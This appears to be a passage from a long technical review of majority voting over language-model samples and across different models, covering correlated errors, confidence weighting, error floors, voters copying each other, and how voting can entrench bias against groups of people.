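Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, four with one answer and two with another. Then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 47%. It would be 100% if all six wrong answers matched and 0% if they all differed. Althoubi averaged C over the questions with at least two wrong samples.

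The table shows the index, in percent, and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics tests with free-form answers. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, and MMLU-Pro offers ten.

| Benchmark | Model | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Under half correct, reasoning off | Under half correct, reasoning on |
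|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 37.9 | 50.9 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 29.7 | 48.7 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| AIME | 8B | 14.1 | 26.3 | 79.8 | 17.0 |
| AIME | 32B | 9.6 | 19.3 | 78.7 | 13.9 |
| AMC | 8B | 21.8 | 25.3 | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| AMC | 32B | 16.3 | 59.4 | 31.4 | 4.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 65.0 | 77.1 | 47.0 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 60.9 | 74.4 | 38.8 | 27.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 60.1 | 74.8 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
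| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 59.0 | 77.1 | 18.6 | 11.4 |

The index rose with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, ten independent comparisons would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all rising. These ten are not fully independent, since they involve only two sets of parameters, and four of the individual differences are small enough to be chance. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 distinct answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on.

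With reasoning on, the model gets fewer questions wrong, and those that remain might be questions with one plausible wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by comparing only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions, by a median of 12.4 percentage points.

Even with reasoning off, wrong answers to the same question often matched. A GPQA question has three wrong options, so evenly spread errors would match a third of the time, but they matched more than 60% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, evenly spread errors would match one time in nine, but about 60% did. Althoubi's explanation for the failed agreement gate, that reasoning concentrates the errors, is therefore incomplete. Neither of Bahuguna's models has a reasoning mode, but their errors could still have been concentrated.

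Reasoning concentrates errors, which should make voting less useful, but it also reduces the number of questions on which voting can go wrong. Althoubi calls the questions with fewer than half of their samples correct the "danger zone". Outside it, a vote almost never went wrong. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning shrank the zone from 36.9% of questions to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The zone shrank by a factor of 3.4 to 6.5 in mathematics, but only 1.4 to 1.6 on the multiple-choice tests.

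A vote can still succeed in the danger zone, for example when three of eight samples are right and the other five all differ from each other. Among danger-zone questions with at least one correct sample, the 8B model's vote was right on 6.7% with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. The 32B model's vote was right on 14.9% and 20.1%, respectively. Both models' votes were less accurate with reasoning on, as one would expect from more concentrated errors, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

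The two effects roughly cancel. Althoubi also tested four other open models, and on MATH-500 a majority vote over eight samples removed a quarter of the errors in both the four reasoning models and the four non-reasoning models. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the non-reasoning models, which had about three times as many errors to begin with.

### Blind spots in long documents

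A model reading a long document may rely too much on the beginning or the end and miss something in the middle. Every sample gets the same text in the same order, so if the model misses a fact in one sample because of where it appears, it is likely to miss it in the others too.

*Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2024) tested eight models, from 3-billion-parameter open ones to GPT-4o, on summarising documents or answering questions about them. Average document length in the seven datasets ranged from about 3,600 to 18,400 words. Drawing eight samples instead of one greedy answer produced a statistically significant improvement in only three of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. The largest of these was from 20.9 to 25.5 points, for Llama 3.1-8B on questions that require facts from several documents.

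Most of this evidence is only indirectly about voting, because GPT-4o read the eight candidates and picked the best for the six datasets with summaries or free-form answers. Only one multiple-choice dataset used a plain count. The decline in summary quality also depends on the metric. Quality fell significantly in 19 of 24 combinations when measured by word overlap with a reference summary, but it fell in only five when GPT-4o graded the summaries. The link to position comes from a separate test, in which Byerly and Khashabi gave the models 2,655 real search queries, each with a set of documents, one of which held the answer. They concluded that errors tied to that document's position recurred across samples, so sampling reinforced them.

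If the order of the documents causes the error, shuffling them between samples should help more than sampling the same prompt again. The wording of a question can also be varied between samples. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, on questions from three benchmarks, with seven equivalent wordings of each question and five samples per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, pairs of Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time within one, so a vote over samples from a single wording misses most of that variation.

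More variation doesn't guarantee a better vote, though. In Liu's test of Phi-4-mini, three votes over varied wordings did worse than one answer to a plain question. Some errors also persist across every rewording. Bahuguna cites Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), who found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of the errors, the model's answers were at least 80% consistent across rewordings, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

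### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain majority vote gives weak and sound reasoning equal weight. If a model can identify which of its samples are better, giving those samples more weight could let a correct minority beat a wrong majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a yes/no question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time. A plain vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than ten would be enough if correct samples counted double.

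Their method obtains a confidence score c(i) for each sample i and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w(i) = exp(c(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(c(j)/T)

The answer with the largest total weight wins. T is a tuning parameter with the same form as the sampling temperature but a different purpose. A very large T makes all the weights equal, which gives a plain vote, while a T close to zero makes the result depend only on the most confident sample. Suppose three samples answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.6 each and two answer "no" with 0.9 each. At T = 1, "yes" wins with 53% of the weight, and at T = 0.5, "no" wins with 55%.

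Taubenfeld and colleagues compared several ways to get the score, including asking the model for a rating, either 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaging the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its reply. In P(True), the method that worked best, the model is asked to rate its reply 0 or 1, and the score is the probability it assigns to "1". The table gives averages over nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The middle column shows how often the right sample scored higher than the wrong one in pairs of samples for the same question.

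| Confidence score | Right sample scored higher (%) | Plain votes needed to match ten weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 52.2 | 11.1 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 56.1 | 14.4 |
| Probability of the reply | 59.0 | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 62.3 | 18.6 |

The 0-or-1 rating was the least useful for voting but the best calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence most closely matched how often the answers were right. A score can be well calibrated just by separating easy questions from hard ones. If every sample gets 0.95 on an easy question and 0.05 on a hard one, the score doesn't help identify which sample to trust on either question.

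Five votes weighted by P(True) matched the accuracy of 8.4 plain votes, and ten matched 18.6, so weighting needed 41% and 46% fewer samples. With the same number of samples, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.6% for five votes and 1.1% for ten, in relative terms, so a score of 70% with ten votes would become about 70.8%. Accuracy rises so slowly after the first few votes that plain voting needs many extra samples to match even a small improvement.

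Althoubi found no reliable gain from weighting votes. The study compared weighted and plain voting 280 times, using seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, reply length and the number of hedging words. Only five gains passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance, and none remained significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. In the rest, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

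These tests could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Taubenfeld and colleagues measured. Althoubi's benchmarks had 83 to 500 questions, and on the largest, a gain of 0.8 points means four more correct answers, too few to distinguish from chance. Taubenfeld and colleagues used 1,320 to 5,761 questions per benchmark, and some of their models were much weaker, which leaves more disagreement that weighting could help resolve. Still, the average gain in Althoubi's data was even smaller, at 0.15 points on the 500-question benchmark.

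The meaning of a signal can also depend on whether the model is reasoning. In a combined score that Althoubi fitted to the 8B version of Qwen3, a higher probability for the answer token counted in favour of a sample when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Weights tuned in one mode could therefore favour the wrong samples in the other, so confidence weighting needs testing on the exact model in use. Its main use is to reduce the number of samples needed, and it can't help when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

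### How much randomness do frontier models have left?

The best models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes than any of those above. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark of easy questions, offers some evidence on whether their remaining mistakes are random. It has 544 prompts that people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

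The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a family of prompts counted only if the model answered every variation correctly in every run, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% up to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

The drop of about 11 points mostly reflects a stricter test, so it doesn't show how much randomness a vote could remove. To pass, a model must get all 16 answers in a family right, across four runs of each of four variations. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would pass only 61% of the time. The actual figure is 86%, which means the errors cluster. A 3% error rate works out to about half an error per family, but all the errors fall in 14% of the families, so those families have three or four errors each on average. A vote would preserve these errors if they came from one variation that the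 model gets wrong in nearly every run, but would remove them if they came from one slip on each variation.

Kelly and colleagues also report that the top five models solved 100% of the families when given four tries. This shows that the models could do the task, but not that a vote would succeed, because a model that is right in one run out of four passes this test and would usually lose the vote. Single-try accuracy was 2 to 4 points below a perfect score, so voting could add at most that much.

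Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Repeated sampling may have the same weakness. It varies the text the model writes but not the picture, so if the model fails to detect the steam over a mug, every sample may start from the same miscount.

The benchmark probably overstates how unstable these models are on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This rule excluded questions that all five models always answered correctly, where voting has no errors to correct.

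Weaker models have more to gain from voting. Among 12 representative models, the least consistent got only 18.6% of the families right every time, although, like the others, it solved at least 98.5% of them when it had four tries. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) shows a similar contrast between two models of the same generation from the same company. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set in every run, so a vote would have changed nothing. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three of its runs, although the two models' first-run scores did not differ significantly. On the other nine, a vote of three would help if Sol was right twice and hurt if it was right only once.

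## Do votes from different models err independently?

Different models tend to be wrong on the same questions, even when different companies built them. Adding a model to a vote therefore adds less information than adding an independent voter would. A vote usually beats the average model in it, but it often does no better than the best one.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose k models vote on questions drawn at random from some task. For each model, write 1 if it is wrong on a question and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of these error records, assumed equal for all models, and let ρ be the *error correlation* between any two models. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. The average of the k records then has a variance of

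(v/k) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average of n independent records would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of votes*:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0, this is k, and when ρ = 1, it is 1. For any ρ between 0 and 1, it stays below 1/ρ, however many models vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common of 100 human labels. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. At the same correlation, five models would provide almost two effective votes and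 a thousand would provide fewer than 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong label.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. It had 2.0 on RewardBench, a test in which the models pick the better of two replies.

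### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors in the 1980s. To make critical systems more reliable, they had several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 versions of a missile-defence program written by students at two universities. They ran every version on the same million inputs. Six versions never failed and the others failed rarely, but two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently.

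Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 how this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ², and the average of θ² over all inputs is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if the models erred independently. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero, so joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

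The same formula applies to repeated samples from one model, with θ = 1 − q. On the 1,000 prescriptions discussed earlier, a single sample is wrong 22% of the time, so two samples would both be wrong 4.8% of the time if their errors were independent across the set. The variance of θ across prescriptions adds 8.2 points, which gives the 13% found earlier. The samples' errors have a correlation of 0.48 across the set, although the samples are independent on any one prescription.

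A vote among different models would correct more errors if the models found different questions hard. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found little sign of such differences when 15 small models estimated quantities. Repeated estimates from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question. But when one model's average was too high, another model's usually was too, with a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values.

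### Why more voters cannot remove the error floor

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that the limit found earlier for repeated samples also applies to voters with shared blind spots. Adding voters cannot reduce the majority's error rate below the *error floor*, which is the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Correlation alone does not determine the error floor. Two of Liu's artificial question sets both have a single-sample accuracy of 75%. In the set where q is 0.9 or 0.4, the error correlation is 0.28 and accuracy with unlimited votes is 70%. In the set where q is 1 or 0.51, the correlation is higher, at 0.32, but accuracy with unlimited votes is 100% because q is above one half for every question. The effective number of votes therefore measures how much the votes repeat each other but does not predict the majority's accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and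 Lim (2026) give the same warning in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

To calculate a floor from a correlation, one has to assume how difficulty varies across questions. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a standard model from statistics:

1. Each voter has a hidden score on each question, √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · ε. W is the same for all voters and represents how misleading the question is, while ε is different for each voter. Both follow the standard normal distribution.
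2. A voter is right if its score is below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is its accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. With unlimited voters, half of the ε values are below zero, so the majority is right whenever √ρ · W is below Φ⁻¹(p).
4. The majority is therefore wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between errors. Li and Hai estimated ρ for 28 models on four yes/no tasks, such as checking claims against evidence and reviewing code. For open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the formula gives an error floor of 13.9%, so even an infinite committee would make more than two thirds as many errors as a single model. At that accuracy, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, close to Kohli's 0.391. Using Kohli's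 figure as ρ would give a floor of 8.9%, which is far too low.

For repeated samples from one model, the median hidden correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. Voting across different models removes some of the error that repeated sampling cannot, but most of that error remains.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that when all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, even the best possible rule for combining their votes has the same error floor as majority voting.

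### More accurate models share more of their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. The measure is informative only for questions with at least three options, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

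More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On the HuggingFace data, sharing a company or an architecture matters more, and each adds about seven points.

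Shared training data and similar training methods could lead different models to make the same errors. Strong models could also share errors because they get the easy questions right and mostly miss questions with a tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key add apparent shared errors, because accurate models agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

Hossain and colleagues tested part of the second explanation on newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each picked the better reply in 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Their error correlation was 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Across all six frontier models in the study, the correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.47, after adjusting for how hard each pair was for five small open models. The cause is still unresolved because this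 adjustment would not account for pairs that mislead only strong models.

The same experiment shows that adding weak voters can increase independence without producing the most accurate vote. Six frontier models cast 1.9 effective votes on RewardBench, and adding the five small ones doubled that to 3.8. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a vote among only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed group did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three.

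Choosing voters from different companies does not reliably make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Turkmen and colleagues found a larger difference on medical questions, with hidden correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different companies. Because the difference varies between studies, a team has to measure the correlation on its own task.

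### The vote and the best single model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, which is 19 more questions than the majority vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

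Whether majority voting helps depends on the alternative. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points more accurate than the average one. Only testing the models on questions with known answers could have shown that Gemini would come first. A team that has such questions should use them to choose a model, but a team without them can use a vote to avoid the risk of relying on a poor one.

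At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the researchers' inference that the models collectively know the answers. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that judge whether an answer is correct. The table compares votes with the best voter, in percent.

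| Voters | Task | Vote | Best voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Sentence pairs, MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Nine models | Sentence pairs, SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Nine models | More plausible explanation, AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Nine models | Better reply, RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| Fifteen models (Manrique and colleagues) | Colombian law | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Best of ten three-model juries (*SLMJury*) | Correct or incorrect answer | 89.6 | 89.6 |

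These comparisons slightly favour the best voter, because the researchers identified it on the same questions they used to score the vote.

Accounting for shared errors when choosing which models vote can reduce error slightly. Turkmen and colleagues selected models one at a time, each for the information it added to those already chosen. On yes/no medical questions, their best group of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for the single most accurate model.

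### 125 votes on each question

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, argue that voting cannot make models more truthful where nothing outside the models can check the answers. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and pooled them into 125 votes. The questions came from four yes/no or true/false benchmarks: factual questions (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense), forecasts of events after the models' training, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They compared five counting rules:

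- the plain majority
- the single most confident answer
- votes weighted by stated confidence
- votes weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be
- the Surprisingly Popular rule, explained below

No rule did consistently better than a single sample. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain, since it used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and only 35 from Humanity's Last Exam. On BoolQ, voting over 25 samples from the same model raised accuracy by 5.9 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 2.2 points for Qwen3-32B, and hardly changed it for the other three models.

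Voting was also unlikely to help on two of the benchmarks. On the forecasts, the models did no better than a coin flip, so their votes contained almost no useful information to combine. On Humanity's Last Exam, single samples were right only 10% to 28% of the time. The exam's creators had kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong, and on a yes/no question with q below one half, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

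The Com2Sense results are inconsistent. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy reportedly fell from 65.0% for a single sample to 41.2% for the vote. If both figures are correct, the right answer must have received at least 40% of the samples, on average, on the questions the vote got wrong. With so many close votes, the winner should often have changed when the researchers resampled at another temperature. Across the models they tested on this benchmark, it changed in only 1.5% of cases, so the two accuracy figures probably don't describe the same answers.

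The team also asked the models to choose A, B, C or D in response to 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, where no answer was correct. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score already corrects for models favoring one letter overall, so these models must have responded to the strings themselves in similar ways, which shared knowledge can't explain. However, the test doesn't show that the same tendencies cause shared errors on real questions, where models have something to reason about.

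### Does voting in mathematics need a verifier?

Wang and colleagues and Althoubi measured gains in mathematics from self-consistency, which counts only final answers. Both studies used the known answers only to score the result. These gains are a direct counterexample to the claims by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that combining answers works in mathematics because verifiers filter out the wrong ones, and that agreement is no sign of truth.

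*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, by Kuang, Wang and colleagues, starts from the finding that a plain majority vote sometimes beats verifiers called process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' mathematics data are inconclusive. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, the most common answer was wrong 3.9% to 25.8% of the time, depending on the model. They do not report single-sample accuracy, so voting may have helped considerably. They also report that one answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses, but they measured this only on problems where a wrong answer won the vote, and wrong answers are bound to look concentrated there.

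*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) offers a better explanation: wrong answers in mathematics are often spread over many values, so the right one can win a plurality even if nothing checks the answers. The yes/no questions in the four benchmarks each had only one possible wrong answer, so wrong votes could not be split this way.

### Counting rules that use more than the votes

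The Surprisingly Popular rule, which Drazen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, can overrule a majority. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose voters are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say "yes" and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that the mistake is common, so they predict that 80% will say "yes". The average prediction for "no" is 8%, but "no" gets 20% of the votes, so the rule picks "no".

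The rule works if a minority knows the truth and also expects the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no such reliable minority among their models. When each model's samples voted separately, the rule's accuracy was always within about six points of the plain majority's, sometimes above and sometimes below. On Humanity's Last Exam, reversing the rule's choices gave 80% accuracy. In an appendix, they credit the rule with large gains on that benchmark, but their reported scores contradict this.

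Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose two other rules. Optimal Weight gives a model with accuracy x, on questions with K options, a weight of

ln((K − 1) · x / (1 − x))

On yes/no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the stronger model outvotes two of the weaker models but not three. No other rule is more accurate if the models' errors are independent given the correct answer, but real models violate this assumption. Estimating the accuracies normally requires questions with known answers, but Ai and colleagues also estimate them from how often the models agree with one another.

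Their other rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, needs only those patterns of agreement. Suppose two models are always right, two others guess at random, and they split 2–2 on a yes/no question. The Surprisingly Popular rule predicts each model's vote from the others' actual answers. Since the two accurate models always agree, it predicts 2.33 votes for their answer. That answer gets only two, so the rule picks the wrong one. The inverse rule bases its predictions on the answers the other models did not give. It predicts 1.67 votes for the correct answer, which gets two, so the rule picks it.

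Ai and colleagues tested both rules on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and Optimal Weight used estimated accuracies.

| Task | Majority | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply (UltraFeedback) | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
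| Risk of leaving a maternal health programme | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The gains over a plain majority are 0.5 to 1.5 points. Some of that probably comes from breaking ties, which are common with four voters. On MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, Optimal Weight raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 24.8%.

Kohli gained even less from weighting the nine judges by accuracy, which raised the panel's score on the MNLI sentence pairs from 72.0% to 72.2%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The weights did so little because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. Even under Optimal Weight, the four best judges would have less combined weight than the five worst, so a 5–4 result could never change. Another method, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes without known answers, lowered the score to 70.7%.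 Weighting is worth trying when the voters differ greatly in accuracy, but then the best voter alone may do as well as the weighted panel.

### Why voters must not see each other's answers

If voters see each other's answers before they vote, they can copy one another's mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, with independent errors. When all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. If two of them copy the first, all three always agree and are right 80% of the time. A 3–0 count can come from either case, so the count alone isn't enough to detect copying.

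Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how far real models converge when they read each other's answers. Up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 hard mathematics word problems alone, then revised their answers twice after reading the other copies' answers. Agreement between copies, on a scale where 1 means all answers match, rose from 0.51 to 0.78. After the second revision, the 30 copies' answers were only as varied as 1.8 equally common answers, compared with about six when each copy revised its work without seeing the others'.

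Discussion improved accuracy no more than revising alone did. Accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 16 points with discussion and 18 points when each copy revised alone, so the gain came from reconsidering the problem. Debate also failed in *SLMJury*, where no debating group beat its strongest member.

A voting system can keep this benefit by letting each model revise its own answer before the count without discussing it with the others. If the models discuss a case, the system should record their separate answers first, because any agreement after the discussion no longer comes from separate votes.

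## Can voting entrench a systematic bias?

Voting makes a model's decisions more consistent, including its wrong ones. If a model is more likely than not to reject a qualified applicant, a single sample may still favor accepting that person, but a majority vote over many samples almost never will. This matters most when the model is biased against a whole group of people, or when developers use the winning answers to train the model further.

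### When randomness rescues a decision

Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*, splits the error of right-or-wrong decisions into bias and variance. Domingos was comparing models trained on different data, but the split also works for repeated samples from one model. For a yes/no question with one correct answer, it needs three quantities:

- The *main prediction* is the answer the model gives most often.
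- The bias B is 0 if the main prediction is correct and 1 if it is wrong.
- The variance V is the chance that a single sample differs from the main prediction.

The chance that a sample is wrong is then

B + (1 − 2B) · V

If B = 0, the error rate equals V, because the model errs only when a sample differs from its favoured answer. If B = 1, the error rate equals 1 − V, because a sample can be right only if it differs from that answer. A vote over many samples nearly always returns the favoured answer, so it brings V close to zero and leaves B unchanged.

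In the earlier example of 1,000 prescriptions, random sampling causes 85 errors where the model's most likely answer is right and prevents 15 where it is wrong. Voting over unlimited samples would remove the 85 errors but add the other 15, leaving 70 fewer errors overall.

When a model's most common answer is wrong and there are more than two options, a sample that differs from that answer may also be wrong. Random variation therefore corrects fewer decisions than it would with two options, and Domingos concludes that tolerance for variance falls as the number of options grows.

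B can't be determined from the votes alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula for majority votes and point out that a wrong favourite generally can't be identified without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one.

### A qualified applicant

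Suppose an employer asks a model whether to interview a qualified applicant, and 60% of the model's samples are "reject". A majority vote of five samples rejects the applicant 68% of the time, a vote of 51 rejects them 93% of the time, and a vote of 101 rejects them 98% of the time. Larger votes make the rejection more consistent, but each sample is still 60% likely to be "reject". The employer may nevertheless see that consistency as a sign of care.

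Suppose the model treats two groups of equally qualified applicants differently. The table shows the gap between their acceptance rates, in percentage points, if everyone within a group has the same chance of acceptance in each sample.

| Chance of acceptance per sample | Gap, 1 vote | Gap, 5 votes | Gap, 51 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 37 | 85 |
| 30% and 10% | 20 | 15 | 0 |

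Voting closes the gap when the model leans the same way for both groups, either by accepting nearly everyone (top row) or by rejecting nearly everyone (bottom row). In the middle row, the model leans towards accepting one group and rejecting the other, and voting turns a moderate difference into near-total exclusion of the second group. If these two groups are the same size, half of all applicants get the right decision however many votes the employer takes, so a test of overall accuracy would not detect the change.

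### Measured effects on groups

Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, measured how choosing the top answer amplifies bias in "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. Software usually acts on the most probable option, which is also the option that would win a vote over unlimited samples drawn from those probabilities. Havinga showed the models phrases written by children, with no clue to the writer's gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash put an average probability of 59% on "girl" rather than "boy", but when its top answer was one of the two, it was "girl" 89% of the time.

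A systematic bias sometimes changes few decisions. Havinga also gave six models 70 kinds of yes/no decision about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, varying only the person's gender. Five models significantly favoured women, but the average probability of a favourable answer rose by at most 1.5 percentage points. Replacing a man with a woman changed the top answer in only 34 to 110 of 3,150 pairs, depending on the model. A shift this small can change the answer only in cases already close to 50%.

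Filtering for confidence can make the remaining answers more biased. Some of Havinga's questions asked which of two people fitted a stereotype when the text gave no evidence either way. Among answers that named a person, keeping only the confident ones raised the share that matched the stereotype from 76% to 85% for two models and from 81% to 100% for a third, but lowered it from 72% to 67% for a fourth.

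Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested majority voting over repeated samples. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B the profiles of people who took part in surveys on three US presidential elections, and asked how each person had voted. The models were correct about 85% of the time, but their predicted vote shares for some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more. Repeating the question and taking the majority did not reduce these errors.

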